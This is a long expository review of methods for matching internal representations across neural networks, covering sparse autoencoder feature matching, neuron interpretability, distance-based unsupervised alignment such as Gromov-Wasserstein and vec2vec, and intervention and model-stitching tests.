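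A fair baseline for the match rate between two models is the rate between autoencoders trained on one model from different seeds, with the same dictionary size and matching rule. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on model A and another, with a different seed, on an exact copy, model B. At the rate Paulo and Belrose found, about 70% of A's features would have no counterpart in B. A missing counterpart is therefore weak evidence that the second model lacks the feature. If 25% of features matched between two different models, that would be about five sixths of the 30% expected for identical models.

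Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space but should not be taken as a complete list of the features a model really uses. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features contributed little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. A plain count of matching features therefore underestimates how far two dictionaries agree on the important ones, because it gives a rare spelling the same weight as a common topic.

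Even the unstable features may reflect something reproducible. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with four directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another with directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Each direction is 45 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine of 0.71, so a rule requiring 0.9 would find no matches even though both sets describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the right subspace but divided it differently with each seed. In such cases, researchers should match groups of features rather than individual ones, as in the many-to-many method from 2015.

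The practical remedy is to train several autoencoders on each model and match only the features that recur. Repeating the procedure on untrained models also helps, since an autoencoder can find features in those too.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once instead of matching two dictionaries. One version, a crosscoder, calculates a single set of z values from the activity of all the models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has a length of 1.0 in model A and 0.02 in model B, the feature belongs almost entirely to A. A universal sparse autoencoder calculates the z values from one model at a time and uses them to reconstruct the activity of all the models. This is a harder test because A's activity alone must be enough to predict B's.

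A shared dictionary avoids the problem of two autoencoders dividing the same plane differently, but some of its matches result from how it is trained. Training favours a single feature over two that are always active together. If model A tracks tanks and model B tracks morning light, one shared feature can represent both as long as tanks and morning light always appear together in the training photographs.

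It is therefore important to check whether each model would select the shared features by itself. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for four language models, includes two such checks. In the first, each model separately selects k features at each position in a text, and the researchers count the features that all four selected. In the second, they find the 50 positions where each feature is most active in each model, then count the positions that appear in all four lists.

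If each model's 50 positions were drawn independently at random from a text of N positions, the expected number in all four lists would be 50 × (50/N)³. For 10,000 positions this is about 0.000006, so even one shared position would be far above chance. With only two models, the expected number is 50 × 50/N, or 0.25, so overlap is less surprising. But this baseline is easy to exceed because all four models read the same text. A feature that responds only to the word "Monday" will have similar lists in every model, but this doesn't show that the models share anything beyond a response to that word. *SharedSAE* also measures what share of the 50 positions contain the same token, which helps identify such features.

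### The return to neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. Nick Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, revisited a neuron in an early image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both cats' faces and car fronts.

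Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model to have one main meaning. This is a better comparison than 1.7% with 90%, because those two figures are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *I Can See Everything*.

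Other studies support parts of this view and rely less on judgements of meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model at every step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single or dominant role, although some had several unrelated ones.

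That sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Matching a larger model therefore means accounting for more active neurons at every token, even if each is easier to describe.

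Another worry about neurons is that one might carry several concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested this by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it makes the same contribution in both cases, promoting the word "John".

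### Choosing what to match

Neurons have an advantage over sparse features because they are part of the model and don't depend on the random seed of a second network. Shea prefers clusters partly because single units seem to have bizarre contents, and the 2026 results weaken that reason if they hold up. But a neuron can be easy to understand in one model without having a counterpart in another, and none of the results from Qwen or Llama measures how often the same neuron appears in separately trained models.

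Cammarata's account suggests that one-to-one matches will often fail between models of different sizes. A small image classifier might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Suppose the small model's neuron is active on the 3% of inputs that show any car, and the larger model has three neurons, for saloons, vans and buses, each active on a different third of those inputs. If each neuron is either on or off, each of the three correlates with the general neuron at about 0.57, but their sum correlates with it at 1. A one-to-one method would pair the general neuron with only one of the three, while a one-to-many method would match it to all three.

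The "John" neuron also shows that we must choose whether to match neurons by their activity or by the words they promote. Suppose a second model uses one neuron for the program and another for the evangelist, and both promote the word "John". Each corresponds to the first model's neuron only part of the time if we match by activity, but fully if we match by promoted words. Both answers are valid, because the first comparison concerns when the models use a neuron and the second concerns what it does.

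Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version is simpler, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and each neuron can be compared with the one in the same position. Shone and Dunlap (2026) make this comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and find that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training. Durrani and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no matching clusters in the last layers. The studies used different models and tasks, but their findings are compatible. If fine-tuning changes how strongly existing neurons respond to each input, the points representing those inputs can move into new clusters while each neuron keeps its original function.

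Clusters are better for studying which inputs a model treats alike, while neurons are better for studying which parts of a model are still present after it is changed. For separately trained models, sparse features that recur across seeds currently seem the most promising individual units to match, because they can use directions that don't line up with any single neuron. We should still be more confident in a match if it also appears in a comparison of clusters or neurons.

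### Labels

Most of these matches use only shared members or correlated activity, so researchers can make them without knowing what a cluster or feature means. They usually consider meaning when they describe the results. Dalvi and colleagues labelled BERT's clusters by hand. Sajjad and colleagues used automatic taggers built on BERT, so some agreement between BERT's clusters and the tags might reflect tendencies that the two share. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* had a language model write the labels after clustering, and Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons.

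Labelling clusters is harmless as long as the labels come after the match. Matching becomes circular if a researcher pairs clusters from two models because both are labelled "function definition". One such cluster might contain the Python keyword "def" and the other the JavaScript keyword "function", with no occurrence in common. Descriptions also vary in breadth. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A looser description fits more neurons, which makes it easier to find a neuron in another model with the same description.

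Tigges and colleagues reduce this risk by testing whether a description predicts behaviour. A judge model given only the description could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A researcher could test a proposed match in the same way, by checking whether a description written for a neuron in one model predicts the activity of the matched neuron in the other. Random text is easy to rule out, though, so a description such as "cars" would pass even if the neuron responded only to buses. Passages about other vehicles would be a better test.

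Clusters are matched because they have nearly the same members, so someone who labels them by looking at those members would give both the same label, even when labelling them separately and without knowing that they match. Both would be labelled "tanks" even if one network tracked tanks and the other tracked morning light, so agreement between the labels is not extra evidence that the clusters mean the same thing.

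## Matching clusters without shared inputs or labels

Matching clusters by counting shared members or correlating activity works only if both networks process the same samples. A stricter test uses only two tables of distances between clusters, one for each network, with no indication of which rows correspond. If the tables are enough to pair the clusters, the matching can't be circular, because it uses neither the inputs nor their meanings. Churchland needed such a method once he stopped pairing points by their causes.

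### Finding the best fit

Suppose network A has clusters for red, yellow, green and blue at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4, so opposite corners are 5 apart. Network B has four unlabelled clusters with the same distances between them. There are 24 ways to match A's clusters one-to-one with B's. To score a matching, we find the distance between each of the six pairs of clusters in A, subtract the distance between their partners in B, and square the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, which is 0 when all six distances agree.

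Four of the 24 assignments fit the distances perfectly, with a mismatch of 0. One is correct, and the other three flip the rectangle left to right, flip it top to bottom, or turn it by 180 degrees. Each of these three gives every cluster the wrong partner. The remaining 20 assignments have mismatches between 4 and 16, so a researcher can rule them out. But a researcher who picks one of the four perfect fits at random has a one in four chance of pairing red correctly, which is no better than guessing without the distances.

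Moving one corner can remove the ambiguity. In this table, green moves directly away from yellow in both networks.

| Pair of clusters | Rectangle | After moving green |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 4 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 3 | 3 |
| Yellow and blue | 5 | 5 |
| Green and yellow | 3 | 6 |
| Green and blue | 4 | 5 |
| Green and red | 5 | 7.2 |

Only the correct assignment now has a mismatch of 0. Red is the only cluster with neighbours at distances of both 3 and 4. Those distances then identify blue and yellow, and the remaining cluster is green. The next best assignment swaps yellow and blue and has a mismatch of 4. If green had moved by only 0.1, the correct assignment would still be the only one with a mismatch of 0, but the next best would have a mismatch of less than 0.01. Separately trained networks differ by more than that, so the best assignment is convincing only if its mismatch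 is clearly lower than that of the next best.

Five equally spaced clusters, the arrangement that neural collapse produces, are the worst case, because all 120 assignments match the distances exactly. Two clusters are also ambiguous, because the single distance between them stays the same when they are swapped. Distances alone couldn't show which cluster contains photographs of tanks and which contains all the other photographs.

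In general, if D and E are the two tables and π(i) is the cluster in B assigned to cluster i in A, the task is to find the π that minimizes

Σ (D_ij − E_π(i)π(j))²

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem, because each term depends on two decisions at once. Whether a partner suits red depends on which partner yellow has. Pairing neurons one to one by their correlations is far easier, because each possible pair has its own score.

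A computer can check all 3,628,800 assignments of ten clusters, but 93 clusters have about 10^144, which is too many to check. For larger problems, most programs start with a guess and keep making small improvements. They can get stuck at an assignment that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists.

Gromov-Wasserstein matching loosens the problem by allowing partial matches. Each cluster gets a weight, such as 1/4 for each of four clusters, and a table Γ records how much of cluster i's weight goes to cluster k in the other network. The method looks for the Γ that minimizes

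Σ (D_ij − E_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

A term is large when Γ pairs i with k and j with l although the two distances differ. The networks can have different numbers of clusters, and larger clusters can count for more. The program shifts weight around the table until no small shift lowers the total, repeats this from many starting tables, and keeps the result with the lowest total. Each cluster's match is the cluster in the other network that receives most of its weight. Researchers check the labels only afterward, to see how many matches are right.

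### Early models in psychology

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) proposed this kind of matching as a reply to Fodor and Lepore. In its example, Joan and John both have a concept of mushrooms, but Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores and John believes that they grow from seeds. Fodor and Lepore would say that the two concepts can be compared only if Joan and John have some beliefs with identical content. Goldstone and Rogosky wanted to show that the distances between concepts within each person's system are enough.

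The ABSURDIST model has one unit for every possible pairing of one person's concept with another's, such as Joan's mushroom with John's truffle. All units start with an activity of about 0.5. A unit's activity rises if its two concepts lie at similar distances from other concepts that already seem to correspond, and falls if rival pairings are strong. Because the pairings develop together, the model can tell apart two concepts with the same list of distances to everything else, by using the distances among those other concepts.

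Goldstone and Rogosky tested the model on random points in a plane and a slightly distorted copy of them. With noise of 0.3%, it found every match in fewer than half of the systems with three points, but in 74% of those with five and 92% of those with fifteen. Adding points creates more possible mismatches, but it also makes each point's position relative to the others more distinctive. With noise of 0.6%, the model matched all fifteen points only 17% of the time. This is still far above chance (1 in 15!, or about 1 in 1.3 trillion), but it shows that a small increase in distortion made the model fail much more often.

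They also added external cues, such as two people using the same word for a concept. In the systems with fifteen points and 0.6% noise, the model got 31% of matches right without cues. If a cue for one correct pair had helped only that pair, accuracy would have risen to at most 35.6%, but it rose well beyond that because one correct match helps to determine others. In the rectangle, knowing red's partner would leave only one of the four perfect fits. Five equally spaced clusters would need four such cues. If a cue is based on meaning, using the pair it matches as evidence of shared meaning would be circular, but the other pairs can still provide independent evidence.

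Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that people can share concepts if their concepts correspond, even if they aren't identical. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may resemble Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond if John's concept of a crocodile fits Joan's better. Because the model receives only distances, it is a good answer to the claim that any comparison presupposes shared content. But it doesn't give the reason Fodor and Lepore ask for to think that paired states mean the same thing. Goldstone and Rogosky themselves say that finding a match does not reveal what the concepts mean.

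Roads and Love (2019) asked in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* whether real data have enough structure for such matching. They built systems of concepts from text, images and audio, based on which things occur together in each. They sampled up to 10,000 mappings between two systems at each level of accuracy, and measured how well the similarities between concepts in one system agreed with those in the other under each mapping. For text and images, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

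Roads and Love did not search for the best mapping, so these figures do not show whether a search would find the correct one. A search returns the mapping with the highest agreement, so it fails if even one wrong mapping scores higher than the correct one. By their measure, about half of the wrong mappings scored higher with 10 concepts, and about 5% did with 59. The errors might often be small, since swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as apple and pear, lowered agreement by 0.16% on average, while swapping a fruit with a musical instrument or a bird lowered it by much more. Adding a third system helped, mostly when there were few concepts. But most of the analysis relied on images that people had annotated, so the "image" system partly reflected human labels.

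### Colours in people and language models

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, searched for the match. They used data from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who rated how different two colours looked on a scale from 0 to 7. The pairs were drawn from 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the colours' HEX codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue. For comparison, the researchers calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB.

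Each comparison uses the lowest-cost result from 500 runs of the search, which did not use the labels. The table shows how each system compared with people who had typical colour vision. The correlations use the correct pairing of colours, while the match rates come from the search. Random pairing would match one colour in 93 on average, or 1.1%.

| System | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
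|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations but very different match rates, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the structure is distinctive enough to identify individual colours. The RGB result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply calculated its ratings from the codes.

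A low match rate is harder to interpret, because matching red to a slightly different red counts as an error just as matching red to blue does. GPT-3.5 matched only 11 colours correctly, but most of its errors were between similar colours. A small distortion can also make a flipped or rotated arrangement fit slightly better than the correct one. Nearly every match will then be wrong, even though the two structures are very similar. The match rate is therefore much better for confirming that two structures agree in detail than for measuring how far they differ.

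Kawakita and colleagues compared ratings, not hidden layers, and leave open whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do. GPT-4 could have learned from text how people describe colours and used that knowledge to produce human-like ratings, even if its internal arrangement of colours is quite different.

### Pictures and words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested the internal representations of more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. For each of ten categories, they averaged a vision model's activity over the pictures in the category and a language model's activity over several phrases naming it. They then searched for the pairing of vision averages with language averages that made the distances between categories in the two models agree best.

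Most vision models did better than the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2 did best, with 80% of categories correct on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, two image sets with the same ten categories. A random assignment would get eight or more categories right about once in 79,000 attempts. Some of the other models, such as CLIP, learned from pictures paired with text, which could itself produce the agreement, but DINOv2 was trained on images without captions.

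The results were not very stable. For DINOv2 and one language model, accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged about 70%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across random subsets of the pictures. The distances changed only a little between subsets, but evidently enough to change which assignment fitted best.

Schnaus and colleagues also showed that the result depends heavily on the search method. On a problem where the best-scoring assignment was always fully correct, two common methods of gradual improvement averaged only 34% and 38% correct. Their own method also calculates a limit on how good any assignment's score can be, so an assignment that reaches the limit must be the best or tied for best. The method could confirm the best assignment in this way for up to 40 categories. Without such a guarantee, a failed match might mean only that the program stopped too early.

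For sets of more than ten categories, they used the known pairing to select the sets on which the vision and language models agreed best. Accuracy was often high for selected sets of up to about 40 categories. This shows that such sets exist, but not how well the method would work on an arbitrary set, and selecting sets this way requires already knowing the correct pairing.

The experiments with ten categories still used labels to decide which pictures to average. In another test, Schnaus and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering program, to divide the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters without labels. They matched the centres of the clusters with the ten category names, then gave each picture the name matched to its cluster. The best combination of models named 51% of the pictures correctly, against 10% by chance. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to matching clusters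 that nobody has interpreted, but the researchers still knew that there were ten categories and that each had a matching name.

Some of the agreement between vision and language may also be unrelated to what the models learned. When Schnaus and colleagues shuffled an increasing share of the correct pairs, agreement with a language model fell steadily for trained vision models, untrained ones and raw pixels. They suggest this happens because pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green backgrounds behind many animals. The agreement was weaker for untrained models, so training adds to it, but a match between pictures and words is not by itself evidence that a vision model has learned the categories.

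A successor, *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), combines several vision models and several language models before searching for a match. Vision models can all process the same pictures, so researchers can align them with one another using known pairs, and they can align language models the same way using texts. Only the link between pictures and text has to be found without known pairs. This approach fits Roads and Love's finding that matching is easier with more systems.

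### Translating text embeddings

Researchers had matched words across languages in a similar way. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts that representations of words learned separately in two languages were related by a rotation, which researchers could find without any translated word pairs.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended this to whole passages of text. A text embedding is the list of numbers a model produces to represent a passage, and their method, vec2vec, translates one model's embeddings into another's. They trained each translator on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million other passages.

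Vec2vec trains a translator network rather than comparing two distance tables directly. The translator is trained against a second network, which learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones. This pushes the translated embeddings towards the same overall distribution as the real ones, but it doesn't ensure that each passage ends up in the right place. To help with that, vec2vec also requires that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back returns roughly the original, and that passages that were similar before translation remain similar after it. For one pair of models, removing either requirement reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

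Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real embeddings was the embedding of the same passage. The match was correct 82–100% of the time for models built on different underlying networks, compared with about 0.01% by chance. For models built on the same underlying network, accuracy was also close to 100%, but untranslated embeddings did just as well, so those pairs are a weak test of translation. A Gromov-Wasserstein search failed almost completely on models built on different networks, even though it had the advantage of using embeddings of the same 8,192 passages from both models.

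The translators were less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy for unrelated models ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy for translations to and from CLIP ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable. In a test with two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for two related models. Jha and colleagues trained the translators several times and kept the best run. If researchers choose that run by its accuracy on known pairs, the method depends on labels.

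The translations still preserved a lot of information about the original texts. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues could recover information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails, using only translated embeddings and a tool for reconstructing text. This is a more demanding test than finding a nearest neighbour, because a method developed for one model's embeddings has to work on another's after translation.

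*mini-vec2vec* (2025) simplifies the approach with linear transformations. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) examines whether the approach can align recordings from different people's brains without shared stimuli. This is harder because brain recordings are noisy and limited, and people's brains differ in anatomy and function.

### When the match is unique

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* when this kind of matching has only one solution. They assume that two models represent the same kind of data, that each gives different data points different representations, and that both assign the same distance to any two data points. The match is then unique if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement that moves any of the data points preserves both the distances and how common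 the points are.

Their main example is a sphere. If data points are spread evenly over it, any rotation fits perfectly. If they are concentrated around one spot, rotations about that spot still fit. With three concentrations of different sizes in suitable places, only the correct match remains. Syrota and colleagues prove that almost any distribution lacks symmetry, because an arbitrarily small change is enough to break a symmetry. However, the example of moving green by 0.1 shows that a match can be unique in theory but too fragile to find in practice.

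Some training methods also push a model's representations towards symmetry by favouring an even spread over a sphere. Many text embedding models are trained this way. The success of vec2vec suggests that embeddings of real text remain uneven enough to match, but training that spreads them more evenly could make matching harder.

The assumption about distances is the most important one. Ordinary distances within a layer often fail to meet it, since two networks with identical outputs can stretch their layers in different directions. Syrota and colleagues therefore measure the length of a path through the layer by how much the data change along it, and use the length of the shortest path as the distance. With these distances, their method matched image models that it could not match with ordinary distances, and matched models of biological cells that were trained on different cells.

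This is a good way to find which points correspond, but even a perfect match is no evidence that the networks have learned the same clusters. The distances now come from the data, so two networks that keep all the data points apart will match perfectly even if they group the points quite differently. For example, one network might place red next to orange and the other might place red next to blue. Ordinary distances would show this difference, but distances measured through the data would not.

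### What the best fit leaves open

The same structure can fit more than one subject, as in the earlier example of four makes of car and four families, which a program would pair with zero mismatch. Even if the fit were poor, the program would return the assignment with the least mismatch, so someone has to decide separately whether the two systems are about the same things.

The usual reply is that large, irregular structures rarely fit each other by accident. A rough calculation supports this. If both distance tables contained unrelated random numbers, the best assignment of ten clusters could still produce a correlation of about 0.65, because there are 3.6 million assignments to choose from. With 93 clusters, it would reach at most about 0.4, because a single assignment has to fit 4,278 distances. Real distances are not random numbers, though, and tables that each reflect a few broad dimensions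 will agree by accident more often. Running the same search on systems known to be unrelated would give a better baseline.

This reply deals with coincidental matches, but Goldstone and Rogosky discuss a case that more structure can't settle. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. A person there would have the same concepts in the same arrangement as their double on Earth, but Putnam argued that the two would mean different liquids by "water". If Putnam is right, even a perfect and unique match doesn't guarantee the same content.

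Goldstone and Rogosky also quote Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who claimed that if someone replaced every name in a huge database of facts with a code such as G001, we could work out the original names from the structure. That may be true, but we would do it by comparing the database with our own knowledge of the world. The match would transfer meanings from a system we already understand, as it did when Schnaus and colleagues named clusters of pictures, but it would not explain how that system got its meanings.

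Researchers make the same distinction when they score these experiments. GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours correctly, meaning that each had the same label on both sides. On Churchland's 2007 view, sameness of meaning depends only on the arrangement, so the best fit should be correct by definition, and the other eight matches would be surprising translations instead of errors. Roads and Love describe a more awkward case, in which the words "fox" and "rabbit" swap places in the text system and the best fit links the word "fox" to pictures of rabbits. Most people would call this a mistake, so they must be judging the match by something other than structure, such as what the words refer to or what caused the representations.

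The labels are independent of the match, which is useful to anyone who isn't committed to Churchland's view. When a search that uses only distances pairs most clusters the same way as the samples do, two separate methods agree. This agreement is better evidence of a shared arrangement than a high distance correlation, which assumes the pairing from the start. But it doesn't show that the networks respond to the same features. A search based on distances would probably also pair many categories correctly between Dujmović and colleagues' pixel network and an ordinary image classifier.

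## Tests of whether matched states do the same work

All the matches so far come from activity that researchers recorded without changing it. To test whether two matched clusters do the same work, researchers have to change the activity in a layer and measure the effect on the outputs.

Networks can hold information that they don't use. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probes with interventions in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activity for the parts of the image showing objects, but changing that activity didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activity for those parts did affect the answer, although probes could read little of the count from it.

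*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed sparse features from a language model that was judging whether statements were true. Some features both helped a probe and influenced the model's answer, while others helped only the probe. Removing features of the first kind flipped far more answers than removing the same number of the second kind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses about what a network uses, and the same advice applies to matched clusters.

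### Removing a matched state from each network

Suppose networks A and B each have a cluster containing the same dog photographs. In A, the researcher takes the average activity for the dog photographs, subtracts the average for all the photographs, and then subtracts this difference from the activity for each dog photograph. The activity for the dog photographs is now centered on the average for all the photographs. The researcher runs the later layers as usual and records how much each output changes, then repeats the procedure in B and compares the two lists of changes.

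Suppose the probability of "dog" falls from 95% to 10% in A, and most of the lost probability goes to "wolf". If it falls only to 93% in B, the clusters have the same members but probably don't do the same work. If it falls to 10% in B but the lost probability goes to "truck", the clusters have the same main effect but different side effects. A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because B may also hold the same information elsewhere in the layer.

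A large effect also needs a control, since any big enough disturbance will damage a network. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) includes one in an experiment where a language model has to infer the task from its prompt. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

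*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) ran the same interventions in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features recurred across four translation settings, which made them look important for translation. Only one feature per model had the expected effect when the researchers changed its activity. This shows that most features chosen because they recur can fail an intervention test, although the paper looked at recurrence within each model and did not test matches between the two.

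### Different hidden layers, same outputs

Comparing interventions on two networks requires deciding what counts as the same change in both. A small linear example shows the problem. Both networks have two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. In the first network, the hidden units copy the inputs and the outputs copy the hidden units. The second network is the same except that its first hidden unit is the first input plus three times the second, and its first output subtracts three times the second hidden unit from the first to recover the first input.

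| Sample | Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Outputs of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |

The distances disagree, as in the earlier example of two networks with equal outputs. The correlation between the distances is −0.99, although the outputs are the same for every possible input.

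Interventions on two networks can be compared only through a map between their hidden layers. Adding 1 to the second hidden unit changes the outputs by (0, 1) in the first network and by (−3, 1) in the second, so changing the same-numbered unit in both makes the networks look different. If we first use the map to translate the hidden-layer change (0, 1) into the second network, it becomes (3, 1), and the outputs change by (0, 1), as they did in the first network.

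The example also shows that reading a property and changing it can require different directions. In the first network, the direction (1, 0) works for both reading and changing the first output. In the second, adding (1, 0) still raises that output by 1, but reading it requires the weights (1, −3), which point about 72 degrees away from (1, 0). If the two layers had differed only by a rotation, the directions for reading and changing the output would still be the same as each other.

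A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x for an input x. For any invertible matrix Q, a network with weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ has the same outputs, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of weights that solve a given task in such networks, and found that most of the set allows almost any arrangement of the hidden layer. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a network with an identical hidden layer but different outputs.

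Nonlinear networks can also produce the same labels from different hidden activity. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images until the points formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants, and the hidden layer did reflect the digit classes before it was changed. Braun and colleagues offer an explanation based on linear networks, where resistance to noise in the weights favours a particular arrangement, which the training data fully determine. Resistance to noise in the inputs and success on new samples do not favour any particular arrangement. Two networks may therefore share an arrangement because training made both robust to weight noise, rather than because they compute the same function.

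Most language models allow fewer changes to their activity patterns than the example does, because they rescale each pattern to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. Murphy and Brostow (2026) prove in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that the next layer can then undo a rotation or a uniform change of scale, but not the slanting used above. This fixes the angles within one model, but two separately trained models can still have different angles.

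### Model stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed a more direct test in 2015. It connects the early layers of one trained network (the source) to the later layers of another (the receiver) through a small trainable map called a stitch. The weights of both networks stay frozen, and training adjusts only the stitch, usually so that the combined network predicts the correct labels. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the receiver's own error.

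Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used this test to ask whether good networks are all similar inside or each different. For image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer the networks were joined at. It was at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labels and the other had learned its features without them. CKA scores for comparable pairs varied widely and were sometimes close to 0.

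A control experiment used an untrained network as the source, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. In another test, early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. A symmetric score such as CKA could only have shown that the two networks were different.

These results supported the view that good networks learn much the same thing, but doubts about the evidence soon followed. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that feeding a late layer of one small image classifier into a much earlier layer of another could still give high accuracy. Because an early layer normally receives something quite different from late-layer activity, they suspected that the stitch was producing some other pattern that happened to work.

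### Stitching networks that use different information

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) tested this with images of digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify by the digit and ignore the colour, and another learned the opposite. On images where every digit had its own colour, the colour network's early layers fed the digit network's later layers with no loss of accuracy at any layer tested.

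The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a source network on plain patches of colour and joined it to a network trained only on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitch on colour patches. The combined network was 100% accurate, while the digit network scored 99% on its own task.

They then replaced the source with artificial clusters of random numbers, one per class, and joined these to the later layers of a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 97–100% at the four latest positions they tried, compared with 76% for the classifier itself on photographs. At the two earliest positions, accuracy was under 5%, so stitching does not always work.

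Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked because the sources were well clustered, and accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters more spread out. A short calculation supports them. Suppose a source has cluster centres at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the receiver has centres p, q and r in a layer of any size. The map

(a, b) → p + a(q − p) + b(r − p)

sends the first centre to p, the second to q and the third to r. Swapping p, q and r in the formula gives a map for each of the other five pairings, and all six fit perfectly. The same holds for ten clusters if the source layer has at least nine dimensions and no centre lies in the flat space through the others. Neural collapse guarantees this for the last hidden layer.

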